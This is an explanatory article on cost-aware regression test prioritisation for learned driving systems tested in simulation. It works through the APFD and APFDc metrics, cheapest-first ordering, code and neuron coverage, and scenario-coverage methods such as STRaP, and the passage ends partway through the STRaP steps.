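# Cost-aware test prioritisation for learned driving systems tested in simulation

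## Regression testing and simulated driving tests

Regression testing means re-running existing tests after a program changes, to check that the change hasn't broken anything. When there are too many tests to run, test prioritisation puts them in an order meant to expose faults early, and the tester stops when time or money runs out. Both practices were developed for ordinary software, where a test often takes a fraction of a second. Developers of self-driving cars now apply them to simulated tests, in which the driving software must complete a whole drive on a virtual road before the result is known. Many of these driving systems also contain neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written instructions. Whether established prioritisation methods still work for these systems depends on whether their assumptions about programs, tests and faults still hold.

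### Tests, suites and oracles

A software test consists of an input and a way to judge what the program does with it. For example, a test of a sorting function might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and check that the output is 1, 2, 3. Testers collect their tests in a test suite, which they run repeatedly over the life of the program.

The oracle is the part of a test that judges the run. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define it as a function that takes a record of what the tester did to the system and how the system responded, and returns true or false. This pass or fail result for one run is the verdict. Oracles are often cruder than the requirement they stand for, so Barr and colleagues compare them with a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if all the behaviour it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts all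 correct behaviour. A driving test that checks only for collisions has an unsound oracle, because a car can run a red light without hitting anything and still pass.

The same survey also defines a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 when a plain yes or no would take too much effort or imply too much confidence. The number measures uncertainty about how to judge the recorded behaviour, but not whether a second run of the same test would go the same way, which is also important for driving.

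A failure is misbehaviour that someone observes, and a fault is the defect in the system that causes it. A single fault, such as a wrong sign in a steering calculation, may make fifty tests fail.

### Three ways to live with too many tests

The obvious way to test a new version is to rerun every test. *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2010), the standard survey of the field, calls this "retest-all" and explains that test suites tend to grow as software evolves, until a full run costs more than the team can pay. The number of changes usually grows too. Because retest-all runs every test for each change, doubling both the tests and the changes quadruples the machine time. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* reports that rising demand for tests has lengthened Google's testing cycles and raised its machine costs, so developers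 learn later than they should that shared code has broken.

Yoo and Harman sort the remedies into three families. One of them, test suite minimisation, removes redundant tests. The tester lists the requirements the suite must satisfy, such as running every branch of the code, and looks for the smallest set of tests that satisfies them all. Finding this set is an NP-complete problem, for which no efficient exact method is known, so practical tools compute a good approximation.

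Test selection leaves the suite intact and picks a subset for the present round. In the survey's strict sense, selection uses the old program, the new program and the suite to find the tests that run the modified parts. The survey takes two terms from Leung and White, who made the first systematic study of regression testing. The tester has to repeat "retestable" tests, which run changed code, but can leave "reusable" tests for the next round because they run only code that both versions share.

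Researchers who test driving software use "selection" more loosely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that predicts from the shape of a virtual road whether a car will fail on it, and skips the roads that look safe. The tool does not use code changes to make its predictions, and could hardly have done so in the experiments because neither of the two driving programs tested had an earlier version. Below, "selection" means choosing a subset of tests by any criterion and skipping the rest.

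Test prioritisation keeps every test in a suite and orders them on the assumption that testing may stop at any point. Formally, given a suite T, the set of all possible orders of T, and a function f that scores each order, the task is to find an order T′ such that f(T′) ≥ f(T″) for every other order T″. The number of orders grows too quickly to try them all. Five tests have 120 possible orders, and twenty have more than two quintillion.

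Yoo and Harman illustrate a good test order with a small example from Elbaum and colleagues. Five tests, A to E, together reveal ten faults. A reveals two, B four, C seven, D one and E three. The best order starts with C and then E, which together find all ten. B reveals more faults than E, but C already reveals some of them, so running B second would add fewer new ones. A tester who had to stop after two tests would therefore find every fault by starting with C and E, but would miss many by starting with A and B.

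Prioritisation and selection overlap, since a tester can always rank the whole suite and run the first n tests. Those tests may not be the best possible set of n, because a ranking has to work for every point at which testing might stop, while a selection method can aim at one known value of n. The stopping point is often uncertain for driving tests, which is a reason to rank them.

Work on robots and vehicles uses the same three families of techniques. Jiang, Sun and Zheng (2025), in *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems*, surveyed 122 studies that could apply to systems built on ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. They counted 65 studies on prioritisation, 43 on selection and 29 on minimisation, with some overlap. But 88 of the 122 dealt with traditional software testing, so most of this evidence does not come from driving systems.

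### What happens in a simulated drive

Road testing alone cannot show whether a driving system is safe. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles of driving to show, with 95% confidence, that a system is 20% safer than an average human driver. Some hazards would still occur too rarely to test this way, and some of these are too dangerous to stage. Testers therefore use a simulator to create the situations they want to test.

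A simulated drive runs as a loop. The simulator models the road, the weather, any other road users, and the car under test, usually called the ego car. Many times per simulated second, it calculates what the ego car's sensors would register, such as a camera image or laser scanner distance readings, and sends this data to the driving software. The software returns commands for steering, throttle and brake. The simulator then advances the simulation by one small time step and calculates the next sensor data from the new positions. The run ends when the car reaches its goal, breaks a rule or exceeds a time limit.

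The loop is closed, meaning that every command affects the data that come next. Replayed sensor recordings lack this property and, as Zhong and colleagues point out, quickly become unrealistic once the ego car leaves the recorded path. Small errors can also grow in a closed loop. A car that turns into a bend slightly late gets a slightly worse view of the road ahead and may then turn even later. Testing one component at a time, for instance by feeding photographs to the network that detects pedestrians, takes much less computing time but misses such effects.

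A simulated driving test is a scenario, which the research literature defines as a sequence of scenes, each a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them. Scenarios can be more or less specific. "The ego car drives fast on a straight road" is a functional scenario. Replacing "fast" with a range of 10 to 20 metres per second makes it a logical scenario. Fixing the speed at 15 metres per second, along with every other detail, makes it a concrete scenario, which a machine can run. A regression suite for a driving system is a collection of concrete scenarios.

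Simulated driving tests can be very simple. In the experiments of Birchler and colleagues, each scenario is a single flat road through green grass on a sunny day, with no other traffic. A program places a few points on a map and draws a smooth curve through them, which becomes the centre line of the road. The ego car has to drive from one end to the other without leaving its lane. Other suites add pedestrians, junctions, traffic lights and rain, and need an oracle that checks more than lane keeping.

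Three simulators recur in this research. CARLA is an open-source simulator of city driving with detailed graphics. Zhong and colleagues list studies that use it to test systems ranging from CARLA's simple built-in controller to openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. BeamNG, which grew out of a commercial driving game, has the most elaborate physics. Most simulators treat a car as a rigid body, whereas BeamNG computes how its parts bend and break, which matters for crashes and for driving at the limit of grip. MetaDrive is a lightweight open-source simulator that assembles roads from standard blocks and has less visual detail so that it runs faster. Greater accuracy generally needs more computing, so the choice of simulator affects how many tests fit within a budget.

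### Who is driving

Self-driving programs differ greatly in how they work. A rule-based driver follows formulas and instructions written by people. Despite its name, Driver.AI, one of the programs that Birchler and colleagues tested, is a clear example. It has no neural network and needs no camera. It reads the geometry of the road ahead and calculates the highest safe speed for each turn as v = √(μ × r × g), where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, r is the radius of the turn and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the highest safe speed is about 32 km/h for a turn with a radius of 10 metres and about 64 km/h for one with a radius of 40 metres.

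A modular system splits driving into stages. In the typical design that Zhong and colleagues describe, the software locates the car on a detailed map, perceives signs and obstacles, predicts how the obstacles will move, plans a short path and turns the path into commands. Neural networks usually handle perception and often prediction, and hand-written code may do the rest. An end-to-end system instead uses a single network to turn sensor data into a path or driving commands. The example in the 2021 survey only keeps a car in its lane, but developers have since built end-to-end networks for city traffic.

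Test ordering is hardest for learned driving systems, which include both end-to-end systems and modular systems with neural networks. But much of the published evidence comes from rule-based drivers, because they are free, simple to run and easy to connect to a simulator.

### The size of the bill

An ordinary software test takes seconds or milliseconds, but Birchler and colleagues say a driving test can easily take several minutes. *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2021), from the same group a year earlier, includes a suite of 5,630 road tests that took 106 hours to run with Driver.AI driving.

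That is only about 68 seconds per test, on empty roads and with a driver that runs no neural network. Even so, a team with ten hours of simulation overnight could run only about 530 of the 5,630 tests, less than a tenth. The car left its lane in 1,045 of the 5,630, so running tests in a random order would find about a hundred of these failures overnight. If all tests took the same time, a perfect order would run only failing tests and find more than five times as many. Prioritisation is an attempt to find more failures than a random order would in the same time.

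Researchers now treat test prioritisation as a standardised task. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini et al., 2026) describes a contest in which a program receives an unsorted suite of road tests and has to return them in order of priority. The organisers drew the suites from a pool of 32,580 tests that had already been run, so they could look up each verdict without running simulations.

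### Six premises

As Yoo and Harman note, testers typically learn which tests reveal faults only when the testing is over. A prioritisation method therefore has to order the tests by something testers can measure in advance and hope is correlated with finding faults. The case for doing so rests on six premises, though not every method needs all of them.

1. Tests that exercise more of the program reveal more faults. A test cannot expose a defect in code that it never runs. Coverage methods therefore start with the tests that run the most code, or the most code that earlier tests have missed.

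2. Similar tests fail alike. If two tests do nearly the same thing, running one of them may be enough, and the time is better spent on a test that resembles neither. Diversity methods measure how far apart tests are and spread the early ones out.

3. Most of the program is unchanged from one version to the next, so old results still inform. A change touches some parts of the program and leaves the others alone, which tells the tester where to look. A record of past failures then says something about the new version too.

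4. A test has one verdict per version. In the example with tests A to E, each test either reveals a given fault or does not. There is no entry for a test that reveals it on two runs out of five, and so no reason to run any test twice.

5. Testers can trace failures to countable faults. The same example has exactly ten faults, and anyone who wants to say what share of them an order has found needs that total. Aryan and colleagues get theirs by counting every failing road test as one fault.

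6. The tester knows the cost of a test beforehand. Without this there is no way to weigh a short test that may find something against a long one that probably will. In their work on prioritisation, Birchler and colleagues estimate the cost of each test from earlier runs, on the grounds that simulation time depends on the length of the road and the effort of rendering it, and both stay fixed.

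## Scoring a test order when tests differ in cost

Testers can compare two orders of the same test suite by running every test, recording which tests reveal which faults, and working out how soon each order would have revealed them. The usual score is APFD, the average percentage of faults detected, which is higher when an order reveals faults after fewer tests. APFDc, its cost-aware version, replaces the number of tests with the time or money spent on them. When some tests take far more time or money than others, the order with the higher APFD can have the lower APFDc.

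### APFD counts tests

Suppose a suite of n tests reveals m faults. For each fault i, find the first test in the order that reveals it, and call that test's position TFᵢ. Then

APFD = 1 − (TF₁ + TF₂ + … + TFₘ) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

The fraction in the middle is the average position at which a fault appears, as a share of the suite's length. Subtracting it from 1 makes a higher score better. The last term adds back half a test, also as a share of the suite's length, which treats each fault as found midway through the test that reveals it. With this correction, random orders average exactly 0.5 when only one test reveals each fault.

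APFD is also the area under a graph that plots the share of faults found against the share of the suite run so far, with the points joined by straight lines. If an order finds most of the faults at the start, the line rises steeply and leaves a large area beneath it.

The formula doesn't include test duration, so a two-second test and a two-hour test each add one to the count. In *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization*, Elbaum, Malishevsky and Rothermel (2001) acknowledged that their earlier work on APFD applied only when all tests cost the same and all faults are equally severe. They proposed a new metric, now called APFDc, that has neither restriction.

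### APFDc counts cost

Let tⱼ be the cost of the test in position j, and let fᵢ be the severity of fault i, a number that the tester assigns to express how much the fault matters. For each fault, take the cost of the test that first reveals it and of all the tests after it, then subtract half the cost of the revealing test:

Rᵢ = (cost of all tests from position TFᵢ to n) − ½ × (cost of the test at position TFᵢ)

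Rᵢ is the cost still unspent when the tester is halfway through the revealing test. If t_total is the cost of the whole suite, then

APFDc = (f₁R₁ + f₂R₂ + … + fₘRₘ) / ((f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ) × t_total)

With equal severities, the formula gives the average share of the total cost that remains when a fault is detected. If all tests also cost the same, it reduces to APFD.

A gain of 0.1 in APFDc means that faults appear sooner, on average, by 10% of the suite's running time. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Test-Case Prioritization on Long-Running Test Suites*, studied software suites that ran for an average of 6.5 hours, so a gain of 0.1 meant that faults appeared about 39 minutes sooner.

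Most later studies set all the severities equal. Peng, Shi and Zhang (2020) do so in *Empirically Revisiting and Enhancing IR-Based Test-Case Prioritization*, giving the usual reason that severities are hard to obtain. This is practical, but it means that a fault that makes a car brush a lane marking counts as much as one that makes it hit a pedestrian. Other industries have the same problem. *Prioritization of Test Cases with Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities*, a case study of certification tests for three smart TV applications, found that test times and severities varied so widely that most existing techniques and metrics were unsuitable.

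### Four tests in two orders

The following suite has four driving tests and three faults.

| Test | Cost | Faults it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 s | 1 |
| B | 120 s | none |
| C | 30 s | 2 |
| D | 240 s | 1 and 3 |

In the order D, A, C, B, test D reveals faults 1 and 3 at position 1, and C reveals fault 2 at position 3. The faults' positions add up to 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, so APFD = 1 − 5/12 + 1/8 = 0.708. In the order C, A, D, B, the faults appear at positions 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so APFD = 1 − 6/12 + 1/8 = 0.625.

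For APFDc, the whole suite takes 450 seconds. In the first order, D runs first and detects faults 1 and 3. D is half finished after 120 seconds, which leaves 330 seconds for each of these faults. Fault 2 is not detected until C runs. When C starts, only C and B remain, and together they take 150 seconds. Subtracting half of C's time leaves 135 seconds for fault 2. The table gives the same quantities for both orders, assuming all faults are equally severe.

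| | D, A, C, B | C, A, D, B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost left at fault 1 | 330 s | 390 s |
| Cost left at fault 2 | 135 s | 435 s |
| Cost left at fault 3 | 330 s | 240 s |
| Sum, divided by 3 × 450 s | 795 / 1,350 | 1,065 / 1,350 |
| APFDc | 0.589 | 0.789 |
| APFD | 0.708 | 0.625 |

An order that starts with D scores well on APFD because D alone reveals two faults. But D takes more than half of the total time, while C and A together reveal two faults in the first 90 seconds. The second order's APFDc is 0.2 higher, which means it reveals faults 90 seconds sooner on average.

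Severity weights could reverse the ranking again. Only D reveals fault 3, and the order that starts with D reaches it much sooner. If fault 3 gets more than four times the weight of each of the others, that order also has the higher APFDc. With a weight of 10 for fault 3 and 1 for each of the other two, D, A, C, B scores 0.697 and C, A, D, B scores 0.597. Setting all weights equal is therefore also a judgement about the faults, even if the tester does it only for lack of data.

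### A variant with a different last term

In the rules of the 2026 competition for ordering road tests, Aryan and colleagues print a slightly different formula:

APFDc = 1 − (CF₁ + CF₂ + … + CFₘ) / (t_total × m) + 1 / (2m)

Here m is the number of failing tests, and CFᵢ is the cost spent up to and including the i-th of them. With equal severities, the original formula can be written with the same first two terms, but its last term is half the average cost of the revealing tests, as a share of the total cost. When all tests cost the same, this term equals 1/(2n), as in APFD, where n is the number of all tests. The competition's last term is 1/(2m), which is larger than 1/(2n) unless every test fails.

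As a result, the variant no longer reduces to APFD when costs are equal, and it can exceed 1. For a suite with one failing test that runs first and uses 5% of the total time, the original formula gives 0.975 and the variant gives 1.45.

This matters little within a single suite. The competition counts each failing test as a separate fault, so neither version of the last term depends on the test order, and the difference between two orders' scores is the same with either version. It becomes a problem when someone compares scores from suites with different numbers of failures, or compares a competition score with one from another study. The competition's random baseline averaged 0.50 on APFD and 0.52 on APFDc. The larger last term would explain a small excess like this, although Aryan and colleagues don't say whether their scoring program follows the printed formula.

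### What a hard budget changes

Suppose the simulator is available for only 120 seconds. The order D, A, C, B has a better APFD than C, A, D, B, but test D is still running when time is up, so the tester has no verdict and has found no faults. In the order C, A, D, B, the first two tests finish after 90 seconds and reveal two faults.

A high APFDc also doesn't guarantee that an order will find the most faults within a time limit. C, A, D, B has the highest APFDc of the 24 possible orders of these tests, but with a limit of 270 seconds it would find only two faults, because D would not finish until second 330. Running C and then D takes exactly 270 seconds and finds all three, even though the order C, D, A, B has a lower APFDc of 0.767.

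APFDc is an average over stopping points. Apart from the correction for half a test, it equals the share of faults a tester could expect to find if testing were equally likely to stop at any moment during the full suite. Few teams test that way. If a team has ten hours overnight for a 106-hour suite of road tests, more than nine tenths of those stopping points fall after its time runs out, so most of an order's APFDc could come from hours the team doesn't have.

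Walcott and colleagues addressed this problem in 2006 with what they called time-aware prioritisation. The tester sets a time budget in advance and looks for the best ordered subset of tests that fits within it. This combines selection with prioritisation, since the tester still orders the chosen tests in case testing has to stop before the budget runs out. Walcott and colleagues searched for this subset with a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate orders, keeps the better ones, and repeatedly combines and alters them.

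If the order within the budget doesn't matter, the task resembles a classic puzzle called the knapsack problem. A hiker has a bag that holds a limited weight and wants to pack the most valuable set of items. In the "0/1" version, the hiker must take each item whole or leave it behind. For tests, the weight is the running time tⱼ and the limit is the budget B. Each test also has a value vⱼ, such as the amount of code it runs. The task is to choose xⱼ = 1 (run) or xⱼ = 0 (skip) for each test so as to

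maximise v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ, subject to t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + … + tₙxₙ ≤ B

The weakness of the knapsack formula is that it adds the values of tests, even though two tests that do much the same thing are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Suppose the value of each of the four driving tests is the number of faults it reveals. With a budget of 300 seconds, A and D fit and have a total value of 3, and so do C and D, so a knapsack solver would rate the two pairs equally. But A and D both reveal fault 1, so that pair finds only two different faults, while C and D find all three.

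*Efficient time-aware prioritization with knapsack solvers* (Alspaugh, Walcott and colleagues, 2007) measured the effect of ignoring overlap between tests. Solvers that ignored it took little time, used a moderate to large amount of memory, and produced slightly to modestly less effective orders. The most sophisticated knapsack solvers did not always find the most effective order, which is unsurprising because the best solution to a problem that leaves out overlap may be mediocre when tests do overlap.

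For ordinary software, where a whole suite may finish in minutes, a slow planning method can use up the time it was meant to save. Simulated driving tests take much longer to run, which leaves more time for planning. The genetic algorithms that Birchler and colleagues used to order road tests added at most 0.45% to the time needed to run them. A team that runs hours of simulation can therefore easily spare the time for a method that takes overlap into account.

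### Cheapest first

The simplest cost-aware method is to run the tests in order of running time, shortest first. The tester needs only the running times from an earlier round, and no knowledge of the program, the change or the faults. In the four-test example this gives the order C, A, B, D, with an APFD of 0.542 and an APFDc of 0.700. This order wastes two minutes on B before D, but its APFDc is still much higher than that of D, A, C, B.

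Studies that included the cheapest-first baseline have found it hard to beat. *Optimizing Test Prioritization via Test Distribution Analysis* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2018) compared it with several code-coverage methods, using both APFD and APFDc. According to Peng and colleagues' summary of the results, cheapest-first outperformed the ordinary coverage methods, which tend to run long tests first. Chen and colleagues also tried a method that weighs the new code a test would cover against the test's cost. It did better than cheapest-first on only 54% of the projects, and its average APFDc was 3% higher.

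Peng and colleagues then repeated the comparison with real test failures from 123 open-source Java projects. Their main method ranks each test by how closely its text resembles the changed code. By APFDc, it clearly beat the coverage methods but only roughly matched running the quickest tests first. The methods that did significantly better combined the text comparison with running times and past failures.

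The suites in that study were short. Cheng and colleagues expected simple methods to do worse on long suites, so they tested 59 methods on ten large open-source projects. After they removed failures from flaky tests and from tests that fail constantly, cheapest-first had an average APFDc of 0.740, against 0.502 for random orders. No other method that used a single kind of information did better, and a machine-learning model trained on all the available features scored 0.736. The best of the 59 methods favoured tests that were cheap and had failed recently, and scored 0.835. On a 6.5-hour suite, it would find faults about 37 minutes sooner on average than cheapest-first.

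The same cheapest-first orders scored poorly on APFD. Tests that failed usually ran longer than most others, so on average they sat about 83% of the way down the list. Yet an APFDc of 0.740 means the typical failure appeared after only about 26% of the running time. The two scores differ because a few tests took far longer than the rest. One test in Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, ran for 15 minutes, or 4.5% of the average time for the whole suite. Cheapest-first orders leave such tests until the end, and hundreds of quick tests can run in the time one of them takes.

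The result depends on which failures count. When Cheng and colleagues put the flaky and constantly failing tests back in, cheapest-first fell to 0.671, while running the most recently failed tests first rose to 0.795. A tester who wants to see every failure as early as possible would prefer the second method, but many of those failures would be unrelated to the latest change.

Cheapest-first may not work as well for driving tests as it did for the software suites. It helps only if long tests reveal fewer faults per second than short ones, as was true of those suites. If exactly one test in a suite reveals a fault, and each test's chance of being that one is proportional to its cost, every order has an expected APFDc of 0.5 and sorting by cost gains nothing. Driving tests may be close to this case, because a longer road usually has more bends at which a car can leave its lane. If all bends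 are equally risky and failures are rare, a road twice as long is about twice as likely to produce a failure. Cheapest-first would do better where the extra time adds little risk, for instance on a long, straight approach to a junction.

With a fixed nightly time budget, cheapest-first order also skips the same long drives every night. In the four-test example, a limit of 270 seconds would leave time for C, A and B but not D, so the team would never find fault 3. Cheapest-first is a good baseline for judging other methods, but a team that adopts it needs some way to move the long tests up the order occasionally.

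### The fault table behind both scores

Calculating either score requires a complete table like the one for tests A to D, listing every test and the faults it reveals. In many experiments, researchers build this table by inserting known faults into a program and running the whole suite against each one. With real failures, they know only which tests failed, and often count faults the way the competition does.

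The table also has to come from a full run. If the tester stops after ten hours, nobody knows what the remaining tests would have revealed, so m and the missing positions are unknown. APFD and APFDc can therefore only score an order afterwards, on a suite that has been run in full. Testers can use them to find which prioritisation method would have worked best in past rounds, but not to choose which test to run next.

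Finally, the entries in the table must not change from run to run. Suppose that D always reveals fault 1 but reveals fault 3 in only half of its runs. In a round where fault 3 appears, the order C, A, D, B has an APFDc of 0.789, as before. In a round where it doesn't appear, the tester sees only two faults, both found early, and the APFDc is 0.917. The score is higher in the round that missed a fault, even though the order, the tests and the driving system are the same.

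## Coverage: ordering tests by what they exercise

Most research on prioritisation has ordered tests by coverage, meaning the parts of the program that each test runs. A coverage tool records which statements, branches or functions each test ran in an earlier round.

### Total and additional order

In a greedy method, the tester builds an order by repeatedly adding the best remaining test by some rule, and never revises an earlier choice. Suppose a driving program has eight blocks of hand-written code, and the suite has four tests.

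| Test | Cost | Blocks it runs |
|---|---|---|
| P, long city route | 250 s | lane keeping, following, pedestrians, traffic lights, overtaking |
| Q, short city route | 100 s | lane keeping, following, pedestrians, traffic lights |
| R, motorway | 60 s | lane keeping, joining, leaving |
| S, car park | 50 s | lane keeping, parking |

The "total" rule sorts tests by the number of blocks they run, which gives P, Q, R, S. Its drawback is that Q comes second even though it runs only blocks that P has already run.

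The "additional" rule Rothermel and colleagues described counts only blocks that no earlier test has run. P still goes first because it runs five blocks. After that, R would add two blocks, S one and Q none, so R is next. S then adds parking, which completes the coverage, and Q comes last.

In a larger suite, many tests would remain after every block was covered. The usual practice is to treat every block as uncovered again and start over. Yoo and Harman describe experiments by Leon and Podgurski in which repeating the process this way found faults more slowly than using coverage for the first pass only. Leon and Podgurski got better results by ordering the remaining tests according to how their behaviour differed.

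### Dividing new coverage by cost

Neither rule accounts for P's running time of more than four minutes. The cost-aware version of the additional rule divides the number of newly covered blocks by the test's running time, and picks the test with the highest ratio at each step.

| Step | P | Q | R | S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/250 = 0.020 | 4/100 = 0.040 | 3/60 = 0.050 | 2/50 = 0.040 | R |
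| 2 | 4/250 = 0.016 | 3/100 = 0.030 | | 1/50 = 0.020 | Q |
| 3 | 1/250 = 0.004 | | | 1/50 = 0.020 | S |

The order R, Q, S, P covers seven of the eight blocks in 210 seconds, while the order P, R, S, Q would still be running P at that point. But P is the only test that runs the overtaking code, and running it last means it finishes after 460 seconds instead of 250. If the nightly budget is shorter than 460 seconds, overtaking goes untested every night, as it would if the shortest tests ran first.

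*An empirical study of incorporating cost into test suite reduction and prioritization* evaluated greedy rules of this kind on eight real programs. Taking cost into account raised coverage effectiveness by 17% on average and by 141% at most. This score measures how quickly an order covers code, not how quickly it finds faults. Chen and colleagues found that a similar rule barely beat cheapest-first when measured by APFDc.

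### Running a faulty line is not enough

A test cannot reveal a fault in code that it never runs, and a test that runs a faulty line can still pass. Suppose a programmer enters the friction coefficient in Driver.AI's formula for safe cornering speed as 0.9 when the true value is 0.8. For a bend with a radius of 10 metres, the program allows about 34 km/h when the tyres can hold only 32, so the car may slide out of its lane. For a radius of 40 metres, it allows 68 km/h instead of 64, but the error has no effect if the car keeps to a speed limit of 50 km/h. Tests on the two bends get the same credit for coverage because both run the faulty line, but only the test on the tighter bend can fail because of it.

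The two greedy rules differ mainly in which faults they can delay. Arrieta (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of White-Box and Black-Box Test Case Prioritization Techniques*, explains that the additional rule can delay faults in code that many tests run, because after one test runs that code and passes, later tests get no credit for running it. The total rule keeps choosing tests that run the same code, which can delay faults in code that few tests run. One compromise is to reduce a block's value each time a test runs it. If p is the estimated chance that one run would expose a fault in the block, the block is worth (1 − p)ᵏ after k runs. Setting p to 1 gives the additional rule, and setting it to 0 gives the total rule.

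### A network runs the same code for every image

An ordinary feed-forward neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The program runs the same code on different numbers whether the camera image shows an empty road or a child running into the road.

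In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that, for most of the systems they tested, a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code.

On such a system, coverage gives the greedy rules no basis for ordering the tests, because every test has the same total coverage and no test adds any after the first. The cost-aware rule divides this same coverage by each test's cost, so it picks the lowest-cost test, starts over, and picks the next lowest. This gives the same order as sorting the tests by cost, but takes more computation.

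### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds the threshold for at least one input) / (number of all neurons)

Suppose a network has four neurons. One image gives the outputs 0.9, 0, 0.3 and 0, and a second gives 0, 0, 0.7 and 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the first image covers one neuron and the second covers another, so coverage is 50%. With a threshold of 0.2, the first image covers both neurons, and the second looks redundant. A test order based on neuron coverage therefore depends partly on the threshold the tester picks.

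Neuron coverage does at least distinguish between inputs. The single inputs that ran all the code each covered less than 10% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues argued that the remaining neurons hold rules that ordinary testing does not exercise. Their example is a classifier that mistakes a face for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active. Testers would miss this error unless they included an image such as a clown's face.

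DeepXplore takes several networks trained for the same task and alters an input until they disagree, while also trying to activate new neurons. The disagreement serves as the oracle: if one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong. On 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, the tool found thousands of errors. In one, a driving network correctly turned left for an image but turned right, into a guardrail, for a slightly darker version. The tool's inputs also had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

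Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks (2019)* describes one family, DeepGauge, which divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. DeepGauge also checks whether tests push a neuron outside that range. The 2019 study found little connection between such measures and how well a network withstands altered inputs.

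### Whether covered neurons mean found failures

DeepXplore searched for disagreement and coverage together, so its results don't show that coverage found the errors. Pei and colleagues noted that high neuron coverage alone may not produce many errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading (2019)* argued that the reported successes of coverage-based testing probably came from the search for misleading inputs. Such inputs turned up throughout the finely divided space of neuron outputs, while natural images were sparse in it. A tool that searches for errors would therefore find them with or without a coverage target.

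In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately raised neuron coverage to see how the resulting tests changed. They took two well-known attack algorithms, which alter an input to make a network fail, and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. In most configurations, higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, although the number should have gone up if neuron coverage worked as code coverage is supposed to. The altered inputs also looked less natural, and the network's wrong answers were concentrated in fewer categories.

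Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found that coverage-guided methods were less effective at generating misleading inputs than gradient-based methods, which follow the direction in which a small change to the input most affects the network's output. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) cite that result as the reason for their own re-examination in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*.

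Researchers are still looking for a better measure. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how the outputs of a layer's neurons vary together instead of counting neurons one by one. It performed strongly in their experiments. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question both NLC and the evidence for it, including how Yuan and colleagues determined which test suites were actually better.

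Two of Kim and colleagues' objections to NLC matter a great deal for test ordering. They observe that NLC is not monotonic, so adding a test can lower coverage, and that the same set of tests can have different coverage depending on the order in which they run. The additional rule needs coverage to be monotonic and independent of order, because otherwise "the test that adds most" has no clear meaning.

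A more basic reason to doubt the analogy with code is that an inactive neuron, unlike a line that doesn't run, can contribute to a failure. If the neurons that normally respond to pedestrians stay near zero for someone in dark clothes at night, the car may not brake. The test that reveals this could activate fewer neurons than usual.

Most of this evidence concerns individual inputs that a tool has altered, and ordering complete drives is a different task. Neuron coverage may distinguish drives even less well than it distinguishes images, because a 68-second drive at 20 images per second gives the network 1,360 images, and two ordinary drives may activate nearly the same neurons. Without good evidence that ordering by neuron coverage finds failures sooner, a team has little reason to order simulated drives this way.

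### Coverage of the code around the network

A modular driving system still contains a lot of conventional code. Its planner may have separate branches for overtaking, giving way and stopping, so different drives will run different branches. Testers can use coverage to order tests for finding faults in that code, just as they do with other software. This doesn't help with an end-to-end system, where the network makes most of the decisions.

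Even in a modular system, how often a drive uses a piece of code may be a poor predictor of whether it will reveal a fault there. In *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tried a simple code-based order on Apollo, Baidu's modular driving system. They inserted a fault into the code, counted how often each driving test called the changed function, and ran the tests with the most calls first. This order had an average APFD of 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for random orders. Counting calls is cruder than measuring coverage, because a test can rank higher just by repeating the same calculation. But all the faults were in conventional C++ code, where a code-based method should work best.

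### Coverage of driving situations

Deng and colleagues' own method, STRaP, measures coverage of the world outside the car. A pedestrian on a crossing or a red light at a junction plays the part that a block of code plays in ordinary coverage. The tests are pieces of driving recordings, which the developer replays through one module of the system after changing it. STRaP prepares and orders them as follows:

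1. It lines up the messages that the modules sent each other, so that every moment of the recording becomes one frame.
2. It turns each frame into a list of codes for what is present, such as a traffic light, its colour and its shape, with 0 for anything absent. If only one module has changed, it keeps mainly the features that this module receives or produces.
3. It smooths out brief glitches and cuts the recording wherever the list changes. A ten-minute stretch of empty motorway becomes a single segment.
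4. It keeps the first 45 frames of each segment, about three seconds, and drops segments whose lists are identical to an earlier one.
5. It gives each feature a weight equal to the number of all frames divided by the number in which the feature appears, and scales the weights so that they add up to 1. A segment's score is the sum of the weights of its features, and the highest score runs first.

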